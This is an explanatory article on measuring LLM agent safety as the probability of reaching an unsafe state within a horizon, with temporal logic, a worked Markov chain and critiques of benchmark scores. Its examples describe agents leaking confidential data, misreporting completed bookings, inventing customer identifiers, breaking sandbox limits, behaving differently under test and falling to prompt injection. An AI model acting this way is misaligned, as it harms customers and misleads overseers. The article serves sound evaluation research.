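# Evaluating LLM Agents by the Probability of Reaching an Unsafe State

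## Runs, unsafe states and the probability of reaching one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. It reads a task, chooses a tool call (such as running a search, opening a file or sending an email), reads the result, and chooses the next call, repeating this until it stops. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, and safety evaluators try to find out how often the agents do harm along the way. An evaluator can judge a chatbot one answer at a time, but an agent can do harm through a whole sequence of calls. Probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science, therefore offers a suitable measure, which is the probability that a run reaches, within a stated number of steps,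 a state the evaluator has declared unsafe.

Suppose a sales manager asks an office agent to prepare a quotation for a customer. The agent can search the company's shared drive, read files and send email. It looks up earlier quotations, opens a confidential file of supplier prices to work out the margin, drafts a reply, and a few calls later sends the customer an email with the supplier prices pasted in. The agent is allowed to read the file, and writing to customers is its job, so neither call looks wrong when checked alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes such effects as "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic".

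A trajectory is the full record of one run: the inputs, the tool calls, their results and the changes to the environment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a chain v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → …, where each v is the state of the agent and its environment together and each arrow is an action. The state includes the environment because the agent's own text can be misleading. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The office agent could likewise report that it shared nothing confidential when the customer has already received the email. So the evaluator defines the unsafe state by facts about the environment, in this case that text from a confidential file has reached an address outside the company.

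For some rules, the state must record what happened earlier in the run. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The current condition of the kitchen doesn't show whether the robot has broken this rule, so the state must also include the time since the robot left. The office agent has a milder version of this problem. Its outbox looks the same before and after it opens the price file, but the risk of the next email has changed.

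### Safety properties and their finite witnesses

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never sends confidential text outside." Leslie Lamport introduced the term in 1977 in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. The same paper introduced liveness properties, which are rules that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually answers the customer."

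Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property P is a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every sequence σ outside P has some finite beginning, its first i states, such that any continuation β of that beginning also lies outside P:

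σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, (first i states of σ) followed by β ∉ P.

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a beginning a bad prefix. For the office agent, the bad prefix ends with the email that carries the prices. Nothing the agent does afterwards repairs it, including apologizing or asking for the message to be deleted. The shorter prefix that ends when the agent opens the file is not bad, because the agent can still finish its work without sending anything. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because the answer may still come however long the customer has waited.

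Recorded runs are finite. If a run breaks a safety property, the record up to that point is enough to establish the violation, whatever would have followed. A clean record shows only that no violation happened in the recorded steps. An agent that the test harness cut off at step 50 might have leaked data at step 51. Evaluators therefore set a horizon, the number of steps within which a violation counts. A horizon also makes liveness rules checkable. For example, an agent breaks the rule "answers the customer within 30 steps" if it has not answered by the end of step 30.

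### From one trajectory to many futures

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Amir Pnueli introduced it to the study of programs in 1977, and Dantas and colleagues find that it has become the dominant specification language in work on verifying LLM agents. A formula combines yes-or-no facts about a state, such as *leaked* or *approved*, with operators for time. G p ("always") holds if p is true in every state from now on. F p ("eventually") holds if p is true now or in some later state. p U q ("until") holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true in every state before that. The rule for the office agent is G ¬leaked, where ¬ means "not". This is equivalent to ¬F leaked.

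"Until" is easy to misuse because it requires the second fact to hold eventually. Suppose the company wants no outside email before a manager approves it, and an engineer writes ¬email U approved. A run in which the agent does all its work internally and never asks for approval then counts as a violation. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that combines a safety property with a liveness property, and they prove that every property can be split this way. The engineer wanted only the safety half. *The P operator*, a page of the manual for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, lists an operator for that half, called "weak until" and written W. It requires the first fact to hold until the second does, or forever if the second never does.

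Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates these formulas on a single trajectory, which is enough to grade one recorded run. But an agent that has just opened the price file has many possible futures, and a statement about the agent has to account for them. In *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, Lamport (1980) asked whether something must happen sometime if it is false that it never happens. The answer is yes on one trajectory but no over a branching tree of futures. The office agent may leak in some futures and not in others, so "it never leaks" and "it will leak" are both false of the tree as a whole.

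*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) introduced computation tree logic (CTL), in which every temporal operator is preceded by A, meaning all possible futures, or E, meaning at least one. For example, AG ¬leaked is true if no possible future contains a leak. Its negation, EF leaked, is true if at least one does.

For LLM agents this choice is too coarse. A model that samples its output gives a great many calls some chance of occurring, though perhaps a tiny one. If the office agent can read the file and write to outside addresses, and nothing outside the model prevents it from sending the contents, then EF leaked is almost certainly true and AG ¬leaked false. An agent that leaks in one run out of three would get the same result as one that leaks in one out of ten million. A system can avoid the problem by narrowing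 what "all" covers. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating robots and other embodied agents, uses only the A marker and applies it to the tree of trajectories that the model generated in the test. This is a strict and sensible grading rule, but a pass means only that every sampled future was safe, which is weaker than what A means in the logic.

### Putting a number on the futures

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published a probabilistic version of CTL, called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in 1994. They wanted to state guarantees such as that a request for service gets an answer within two seconds with probability at least 98%. PCTL replaces CTL's A and E with a bound on a probability.

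The probability is defined over the set of futures. A CTL formula such as AG ¬leaked is either true or false at a given state, so its probability is not well defined, as Wang and colleagues point out. They remove the A and measure the total probability of the futures in which the remaining formula, G ¬leaked, holds. The violation probability is one minus that total.

PCTL-style notation comes in two forms, and an evaluation can use both:

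- P=?[F≤k unsafe] is a question. The answer is a number, the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state within k steps.
- P≤0.01[F≤k unsafe] is a requirement. It is true if that number is at most 0.01 and false otherwise.

PRISM evaluates both from the model's initial state unless the user picks another. The initial state matters a good deal, as the office agent example will show.

To compute an answer, we need a model of how the agent moves between states, and the simplest is a Markov chain. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define a discrete-time Markov chain as a set of states, an initial state, a table giving the probability of moving from each state to every state, itself included (so that every row adds up to 1), and a labelling of the facts true in each state. The next state depends only on the present one. Lamport had already imposed a similar condition on programs, without the probabilities,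 requiring that what a program can do next depend on its current state and not on how it got there. A program always meets this condition if its state includes all its variables. For an LLM agent, the condition is an assumption that may not hold, because the LLM reads its whole history before each call, and two runs in the same state of a four-state model may have very different histories.

Here is a chain for the office agent, with one tool call as one step. The numbers are invented.

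| From | to clean | to holding data | to leaked | to finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| holding data | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| leaked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In "clean" the agent has not opened the confidential file. In "holding data" it has, and the contents are in its context. "Leaked" and "finished" are absorbing states, meaning that a run which enters one never leaves. Treating "finished" this way follows Alpern and Schneider, who extend a finished run by repeating its last state. "Leaked" is absorbing because a violation of a safety property cannot be undone. A real agent might carry on working after sending the email that leaks the data, but its run would still be a violation, so the chain need not follow it further.

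Write c for the probability of ever leaking from "clean" and h for the same probability from "holding data". From "leaked" the probability is 1, and from "finished" it is 0. Now look one step ahead. An agent that is holding data stays there with probability 0.5, and then its chance of leaking is h again; it leaks at once with probability 0.05; or it finishes. The same reasoning applies to "clean". This gives one linear equation for each state:

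h = 0.5h + 0.05·1 + 0.45·0

c = 0.5c + 0.2h + 0.3·0

The first equation gives 0.5h = 0.05, so h = 0.10. Substituting this into the second gives 0.5c = 0.02, so c = 0.04, which means a run that starts clean ends in a leak 4% of the time.

We can check this by finding r, the probability that a clean run ever opens the file. It satisfies r = 0.5r + 0.2, so r = 0.4, and the probability of a leak is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. In larger chains, the solver must first find every state from which no path leads to a leak and set its probability to 0. The equations then have exactly one solution, whereas without this step the equation for "finished" would be x = x, which any number satisfies.

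No call in this chain leaks with probability above 0.05, and a call made from "clean" never leaks. An evaluator who tested isolated calls, each from a fresh start, would therefore report no risk. The 4% comes entirely from runs that pass through the middle state.

The horizon requires a slightly different calculation. Let c(k) and h(k) be the probabilities of leaking within k steps. With no steps left, both are 0. With k steps left, the agent takes one and has k − 1 remaining:

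h(k) = 0.5·h(k−1) + 0.05

c(k) = 0.5·c(k−1) + 0.2·h(k−1)

| Steps k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(k), from holding data | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0875 | 0.09375 | 0.096875 | 0.10 |
| c(k), from clean | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0275 | 0.0325 | 0.04 |

So P=?[F≤5 leaked] from "clean" is 0.0325. The requirement P≤0.01[F≤k leaked] holds for a horizon of two steps and fails for three. In general, c(k) = 0.04 × (1 − (k+1)/2ᵏ), which approaches 0.04 quickly because runs in this chain are short.

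PCTL also allows one probability statement inside another. The company might tolerate a small overall risk but require that, whenever the agent holds confidential data, the chance of a leak in the next five steps is at most 5%. The overall probability of 0.0325 would pass a 5% limit, but the agent fails the stricter rule because its five-step probability of a leak from "holding data" is 0.096875. The overall probability is low largely because 60% of runs never open the file.

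The chain also shows how "with probability 1" differs from "in all futures". The CTL formula AF (leaked ∨ finished) means that every run eventually reaches "leaked" or "finished". It is false here because one possible run stays in "clean" forever. That run has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × …, which is zero, so the PCTL formula P≥1[F (leaked ∨ finished)] is true. The PCTL result is usually more useful to an evaluator.

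### What the number depends on

An evaluator doesn't know a real agent's transition probabilities and has to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state from repeated runs or from a chain fitted to recorded runs. The estimate is meaningful only if the evaluator states the agent version, the environment, the task distribution, the unsafe condition and the horizon. A change in any of these can alter the probability by a large factor, even in this small example.

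The version has to cover more than the model. Anthropic notes that an evaluation of "an agent" tests the model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, runs its tools and returns the results. Suppose the developer keeps the same model but adds a line about confidential files to its instructions, so that the leak probability per call falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the probability of finishing rises by the same amount. Then h drops to 0.02 and c to 0.008, a fifth of the old value. Readers could not tell the two agents apart from a report that names only the model.

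The environment can have as large an effect. If the mail server blocks half of the leaking emails and the agent then continues, c falls from 0.04 to about 0.021. The drop is slightly less than half because an agent whose email was blocked still has the data and may try again.

Runs can start in different states, so the average leak probability depends on the mix of tasks. When a user attaches the confidential file to the request, the run begins in "holding data", with a leak probability of 0.10. If half the tasks in a test suite are like this, the average is 0.07. If only one request in twenty is like this in actual use, the average there is 0.043.

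Wang and colleagues leave the definition of the unsafe condition to domain experts. An expert who counts opening the file as the violation gets a probability of 0.4 from the same chain, ten times the probability of a leak. Two evaluators who both report "data exposure" could mean either the opening or the leak.

A horizon of five calls captures about four fifths of this agent's eventual risk, but the agent rarely runs for long. Dantas and colleagues put short plans at 5 to 30 actions and long plans, in software engineering or web navigation, at 50 to more than 500. An estimate that covers only the first 30 calls of a long run may leave out most of the risk. The horizon also covers only one run, and a deployed agent makes many. If each run has a 0.04 probability of a leak, the probability of at least one leak in 17 independent runs is about one half.

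## What current agent benchmarks measure

Published safety scores for LLM agents are usually percentages. Most of them don't measure the probability of a violation, though readers can easily mistake them for it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some rules are applied to single actions, some compare the environment's final state with a correct one, and some are applied to the whole trajectory. The same agent can get very different percentages under these rules.

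The office agent shows how far apart the percentages can be. Write T(clean) for the average number of steps in a run that starts in "clean", and T(holding) for the average from "holding data". Each run takes one step and then continues from wherever that step led:

T(holding) = 1 + 0.5·T(holding)

T(clean) = 1 + 0.5·T(clean) + 0.2·T(holding)

This gives T(holding) = 2 and T(clean) = 2.8. A run leaks with probability 0.04 and stops when it does, so leaks make up 0.04 / 2.8, or about 1.4%, of all actions.

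| What the evaluator counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| actions that leak | 1.4% |
| runs with a leak | 4% |
| runs with a leak, among runs that open the file | 10% |
| batches of eight runs with at least one leak | 28% |

All four figures are correct, but only the second is the violation probability defined in the previous section. The per-action rate is the lowest, and a developer can lower it further without preventing any leaks. Suppose the agent makes many more harmless searches, so that at each step it stays in "clean" with probability 0.9, opens the file with probability 0.04 and finishes with probability 0.06. It still opens the file in 40% of runs and leaks in 4%, but the average run now has 10.8 steps, so the per-action rate drops to 0.37%.

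### Scores for single actions

A rule for single actions can still take account of what came before. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces SafeActBench, a benchmark in which an agent must investigate before it acts. A consequential action *a* has a set of requirements R(a), and the rule is:

Supported(a) ⇔ every r in R(a) is established before a.

The office agent might be allowed to email a quotation only if it has already checked the customer's identity and the text contains nothing confidential.

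SafeActBench then combines these judgements over a whole case. A case fails if any component is missing, so the headline score is a share of cases rather than actions. The best configuration, Claude-5 in the Claude Code harness, succeeds in 67.2% of cases, and the same model in the Inspect harness succeeds in 63.4%. The benchmark also has an older format that scores only the decision the agent submits, and the best configuration reaches 97.7% in that format. In the four formats that also set conditions on the investigation and the calls, it scores between 60.3% and 65.9%. These formats may differ in more than their scoring, but the gap of more than thirty points suggests that agents often state the right decision without having taken the right steps. The 32.8% of cases that the best configuration fails is not a violation rate, because the failures include incomplete investigations as well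 as wrong actions.

AI companies sometimes publish rates with an even smaller unit. Anthropic reported that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, its Claude Mythos 5.1 model took certain unwanted actions to finish a user's task. A completion is one model response, and an agent may produce hundreds on a long task. If each run had 500 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 5% of runs contained an incident. The share would be lower if incidents clustered in a few runs, but a per-completion rate doesn't show whether they do.

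### Scores for the final state

The best-known benchmark that scores outcomes is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built around customer service. The agent works for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database, and a second LLM plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

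Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Each is 0 if its condition fails. Every customer's instructions are worded so that only one final database is correct under the policy. This makes scoring fast and objective, whatever course the conversation takes.

The program checks only the final state, not the steps the agent took to reach it. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. This breaks the policy, yet the agent can receive the full reward. So can an agent that opens a record it wasn't allowed to read, or one that changes an order and then changes it back. In the office agent's chain, "leaked" is an absorbing state, so the final state shows whether a leak happened. In a benchmark, a final-state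 check can detect a violation only when the environment keeps a permanent record of it. A list of sent emails is such a record, but a database of orders usually isn't.

An agent that gives up halfway through a τ-bench task gets a reward of 0 because it leaves the database in the wrong state, even if it harmed nobody. One minus the τ-bench score therefore counts harmless failures together with harmful ones, and it omits violations in runs that end in success.

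τ-bench has had several successors. Its second version, τ²-bench, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, so that the agent must guide the customer through repairs. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes its scoring in the airline and retail domains as the same two checks, on the database and on what the agent communicated. Sierra, the company where the τ-bench researchers worked, then released τ³-bench, with tasks that require searching large collections of company documents, tasks for voice agents, and repairs to older tasks. In Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench*, the agent has to build a customer-service agent, which then serves simulated customers. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passes 23.9% of the simulations, compared with 82.2% for an agent that experts built.

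Scores on the original domains have risen considerably since 2024, when the best agents, using GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and repaired it. It found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so an agent could match the correct database only by luck. On the repaired version, Claude Fable 5 completes 84.5% of retail, 90.7% of airline and 99.4% of telecom tasks. These are all completion rates, so a score of 99.4% does not mean that the agent breaks a rule in only 0.6% of runs.

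### Repeating a task: pass@k and pass^k

An agent that samples its output may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so benchmarks use two scores for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test k candidate programs and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, because a company can't ask a customer to repeat a conversation several times and choose the best result.

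Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and s of the runs succeed. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(s, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the first line is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 runs and 6 successes, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the task's pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Only one pair contains two failures, so its pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. Squaring the success rate gives 0.75² = 0.56 for pass^2, which is slightly too high on average. For k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are equal.

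Both formulas are computed for each task and then averaged across tasks. Averaging the success rates first and then raising the result to a power can give a different answer. If an agent always completes one task and never completes another, its average success rate is 0.5, and 0.5⁴ is about 0.06. But pass^4 is 1 for the first task and 0 for the second, so the benchmark's pass^4 is 0.5. The average of the powers is never smaller than the power of the average, and the two are equal only if all tasks are equally hard.

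The difference can be large. When Sierra released the document-search tasks in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. If the model had had the same 25.5% chance of success on every task, it would have completed a task four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. It must therefore have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

The same distinction matters for violations. Suppose the office agent leaks with probability 0.4 on one task in ten and never on the rest. Its average violation probability is still 0.04. If 17 customers each send a different request, drawn at random, the chance of at least one leak is still about one half. If one employee draws a single task at random and repeats it 17 times, the chance is only about 10%, because the agent never leaks on nine in ten tasks. An evaluator estimating the risk to a company with many different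 customers should average the violation probability across tasks before calculating the chance of a leak over many requests. A pass^k-style score measures the risk in the employee's case, where the same task is repeated.

### Scores for whole trajectories

In several benchmarks from 2026, a trajectory is unsafe if any action in it broke a rule. On a recorded run, this is the temporal logic formula F unsafe ("eventually unsafe"). The share of unsafe trajectories in a test therefore estimates the probability that this formula holds for the tested agent and tasks.

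*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the unsafe action rate. It is the fraction of runs, not of individual actions, that contain at least one executed violation. Actions that a guard blocks in time do not count. The paper compares this rate with the attack success rate, the fraction of runs in which the agent completes the harmful goal. On 101 requests from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful requests that take several tool calls to carry out, GPT-5.4-nano completed the harmful goal in 13.9% of runs but committed a violation in 51.5%. The attack success rate leaves out a run in which the agent starts a fraud and then gets stuck, even if the agent has already sent the first fraudulent message.

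The study's main experiment gave agents "skills", written instructions for ordinary tasks such as uploading files. Across five models and three benchmarks, skills raised the unsafe action rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 6.1. The study also compared runs on the same requests with and without skills. In 50 cases, the run was safe without skills but unsafe with them. In 24 of these, the agent never completed the harmful goal, so scoring only completed attacks would have missed almost half of the change. However, these rates apply to harmful requests and do not measure how often an agent does damage while carrying out an innocent one, as the office agent does.

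Researchers also disagree on which parts of a trajectory can make it unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, looks for unsafe behaviour at any point in the trajectory, including in the model's written reasoning. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), Feng, Lin and colleagues leave reasoning out because most agent products don't expose it and because they want to judge what the agent did. A model that plans a leak in its reasoning and then drops the idea could be unsafe under the first definition but safe under the second.

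Feng and colleagues built 1,600 test cases. Each consists of a violation to look for, a starting state, and a fixed program that reads the trajectory and the final state and returns 1 if the violation happened. Because the program reads the trajectory, it can detect violations that leave no trace in the final state, which τ-bench misses. In tests on four agent products, the average violation rate reached 93.9% when an attacker controlled the user's messages and could also alter tool results. The rate with ordinary customers would be very different. AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark from 2024, also focuses on attackers. It covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that the agent will read. Agent-SafetyBench, also from 2024, covers a wider range of failures. Dantas and colleagues report that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on its 2,000 test cases, but that result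 is old and is weak evidence about current models.

For reliability in ordinary use, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine frequency with severity. An LLM judge checks each task for violations of a list of constraints, and S_comp is the share without any. So 1 − S_comp estimates the violation probability. Each violating task also gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation, and the safety score is:

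1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violating tasks)

The researchers keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would otherwise look nearly perfect. Multiplying the violation rate by severity creates a milder form of the same problem. If the office agent's leaks have severity 1, it scores 0.96, the same as an agent that commits minor violations of severity 0.25 in 16% of runs. The score doesn't distinguish rare, severe violations from frequent, minor ones, and that difference would probably matter to a company buying an agent.

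A laboratory can also report a rate per scenario. For example, it might report that a model tested in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, used files from outside the sandbox in 3% of scenarios.

Such a rate is close to a violation probability, since the unsafe event is defined by what the agent did and each scenario counts once. If testers run every scenario once, the rate is the share of unsafe runs. If they run each one several times, "3% of scenarios" could mean the average violation rate across runs or the share of scenarios with at least one violation, which is usually higher. Either way, the percentage applies only to that sandbox and set of scenarios, and the model may act differently when a scenario looks like a test.

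*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read an agent's finished trajectory and correctly judge it safe or unsafe. It contains 1,000 trajectories, averaging nine turns, each with a single safe or unsafe label. LLMs generated them from planned scenarios, often in pairs with a safe and an unsafe version of the same events, so the number of unsafe trajectories, 497, reflects the design and not any agent's violation rate. GPT-5.4 found 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, but 31.5% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy, was 76.7%. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on three other sets, ASSEBench, Pre-Ex-Bench and R-Judge. An automated judge's errors carry over into any violation rate computed from its verdicts.

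### Safe success and the "verifier tax"

An agent can reach a violation rate of zero by declining every task, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) points out about its own measure of harmful actions. Evaluators can guard against this by requiring success and safety in the same run. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define the safe success rate (SSR) over n runs as:

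SSR = (1/n) × Σ Reward_i × (1 − Violation_i)

Reward_i is 1 if run i ends in the correct final state under τ-bench's rule, and Violation_i is 1 if the run's trajectory contains at least one violation. The unsafe success rate is the ordinary success rate minus SSR. Dantas and colleagues use temporal logic to define safe success the same way, requiring that the agent complete the task correctly and that its trajectory satisfy the safety property φ.

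SSR does not determine the violation probability. A run can also fail safely or unsafely, and the violation probability is the unsafe success rate plus the share of runs that fail unsafely. An agent with an SSR of 5% could break rules in almost every run, or it could rarely break any but fail most tasks.

Sah and colleagues used the score to study verifiers, which check each proposed action before the system executes it. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. In the simplest of three designs, the model's calls went straight to the environment. In the other two, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and in one of these the verifier received the company's policy rules. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again, up to three attempts per turn. Each model ran every task three times in each design, which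 produced 2,970 trajectories in total. An auditing program searched them for three kinds of violation: changing data before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up identifiers.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
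| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the study, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this contrast the most consequential empirical finding in their review, but note that it rests on a single study. The verifier didn't lower safe success, which was already close to zero without it and stayed there or rose a little with it. Overall success hardly changed, except that GLM-4-9B lost a few points in the airline domain. The clear drawback was extra computation, as the designs with a verifier used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much text per run.

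The 94.1% interception rate covers only proposals that the verifier identifies as unsafe, so violations can still occur in nearly every run. In retail, 93.7% of all GPT-OSS-20B runs contained a made-up identifier. In one example without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted it. A verifier might well have allowed this call, because its printed instructions told it to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, since the agent needs such a search to identify anyone. The auditing program therefore counted as violations some calls that the verifier was instructed to approve.

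The 94.1% is a share of proposals rather than runs. If a verifier caught each unsafe proposal with that probability, independently, a run with ten such proposals would still have a 46% chance that at least one got through. The system also executed the agent's last proposal after three rejections in one turn, so a run could add three interceptions to the count and still contain a violation. This happened in only 28 runs, so it explains little of the result. Both models are also far weaker than current ones, and the study can't show whether stronger agents would recover better after a rejection.

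### What the scores still leave out

A trajectory score estimates whether a run is "eventually unsafe", meaning that it reaches an unsafe state at some point. Estimating the probability of a violation also requires repeated runs, a horizon, a distribution of tasks and a measure of uncertainty. Recent work includes each of these, but seldom all of them together.

Repeated runs are standard in the τ-bench family, and Rabanser and colleagues also repeat tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with and without skills using one trajectory per request in each condition, and their AgentHarm counts accordingly add up to 101. With only one run per condition, a change on a single request is hard to interpret. If an agent violates a rule with probability 0.3 on some request, two identical runs will give different results 42% of the time. On AgentHarm, 14 requests went from safe to unsafe when the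 researchers added skills, and 6 went from unsafe to safe. Some changes in both directions are expected by chance, so the rise in the average is better evidence than the list of changed cases.

Few definitions of an unsafe trajectory include a horizon. The definitions from Feng and colleagues and *AgentDoG* cover runs of any length, so the score depends on when the agent or the test harness happened to stop. Sah and colleagues come closest to what is needed, setting limits of 15 and 30 turns and reporting the share of tasks completed within k turns. For GLM-4-9B without a verifier in the airline domain, that share was 2.7% at 5 turns, 14.7% at 10, 22.0% at 15 and 28.7% at 30. This is the same kind of curve as the office agent's leak probabilities c(k), but for success instead of leaks. Evaluators could use the same recordings to plot a curve for violations by noting the turn at which the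 agent first broke a rule in each run.

Benchmark designers usually choose the mix of tasks. τ-bench gives each of its 115 retail tasks equal weight, and Feng and colleagues assemble cases from lists of risks, attack methods and environments. Both are sensible ways to get broad coverage, but neither reproduces how often each situation arises in use. The office agent's average leak probability depended on how many tasks had the confidential file attached. Adjusting the mix to match actual use could change the result more for a real benchmark full of rare, difficult cases.

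Papers differ in how they report uncertainty. Yano and colleagues give a standard deviation over three trials, and Sah and colleagues give standard errors, while Zhang and colleagues give their main results as single percentages. A reported spread may cover only the variation between repeated runs and not the variation from the choice of tasks. It can also mislead when the measured rate is very low or very high. Sah and colleagues report several safe success rates as 0.0 ± 0.0 because all three runs of the test set produced no safe success, but the true probability could still be above zero, and a confidence interval would include such values.

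Some runs break down before they finish, and how evaluators count them can change a score greatly. The original τ-bench software treats empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retries them up to three times, and then drops the run from the average. Yano and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of models that often break down. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% in the airline domain under the original rule and 28.7% when they counted these runs as failures. The trajectory scores may have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues compute their rate over "evaluated trajectories" and report 8.4% for gpt-oss-20b on AgentHarm. No whole number out of 101 requests gives that percentage, but 8 out of 95 does, so some runs were probably left out of the count.

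Dropping such runs can raise or lower the estimated violation probability. Suppose the office agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 40 leak and 100 crash before leaking or finishing. Dropping the crashed runs gives 4.4%, and counting them as safe gives 4.0%. If all of them would have gone on to leak, the rate would be 14%. Readers can work out this range if the evaluator reports the number of unresolved runs. Stating a horizon also reduces the number of unresolved runs, because a run that is still going after 30 steps without a leak is safe for a horizon of 30. Only runs that crashed earlier without leaking remain unresolved.

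## Turning a safety rule into a check on a trajectory

To count unsafe trajectories, an evaluator needs a procedure that checks whether a recorded run is unsafe. Suppose the office agent's company has the rule "never email outside after reading confidential data unless a person has approved". The evaluator writes this rule as a temporal logic formula and decides which of the formula's facts hold at each step of the run. A small program then tracks the order of events to check whether the run broke the rule.

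The rule needs three facts:

- *read*: at this step, the agent opened a confidential file.
- *approved*: at this step, a person approved sending.
- *sent*: at this step, the agent sent an email to an outside address.

With W for "weak until" and an arrow for "if … then", one way to write it is:

G(read → (¬sent W approved))

Whenever the agent reads confidential data, it must send nothing outside until a person approves, and nothing at all if nobody does. This rule is stricter than the earlier definition of a leak because it covers every outside email, whatever the contents. That makes it easier to check, but it also flags harmless messages.

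The English sentence can be interpreted in other ways. The formula above requires fresh approval each time the agent reads a confidential file, so earlier approval doesn't count. If one approval at any time should cover the whole run, the formula is (read → (¬sent W approved)) W approved. If every email needs its own approval, it is G(read → G(sent → cleared)), where *cleared* means that a person approved that particular email. Suppose the manager approves, the agent reads the file, and the agent then sends an email. This run violates the fresh-approval version and satisfies the one-approval version. It satisfies the per-email version only if the manager approved that email. The evaluator can describe this run to the company and ask whether it is acceptable, without showing the formulas.

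### From facts to a verdict

Deciding which facts hold at each step is called labelling. Here a step is one tool call with its result, so at most one of the three facts holds at a time. The program that reads the labels can be a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them according to fixed rules. For the fresh-approval version it has three:

- From "free", *read* leads to "locked".
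- From "locked", *approved* leads back to "free" and *sent* leads to "violated".
- "Violated" is absorbing.

In every other case the automaton stays where it is.

| Step | Safe run | State | Unsafe run | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches old quotations | free | searches old quotations | free |
| 2 | opens the price file (*read*) | locked | opens the price file (*read*) | locked |
| 3 | drafts a reply | locked | drafts a reply | locked |
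| 4 | asks the manager, who agrees (*approved*) | free | emails the customer (*sent*) | violated |
| 5 | emails the customer (*sent*) | free | asks the manager, who agrees (*approved*) | violated |

Both runs contain the same five calls, so no check of isolated calls could tell them apart.

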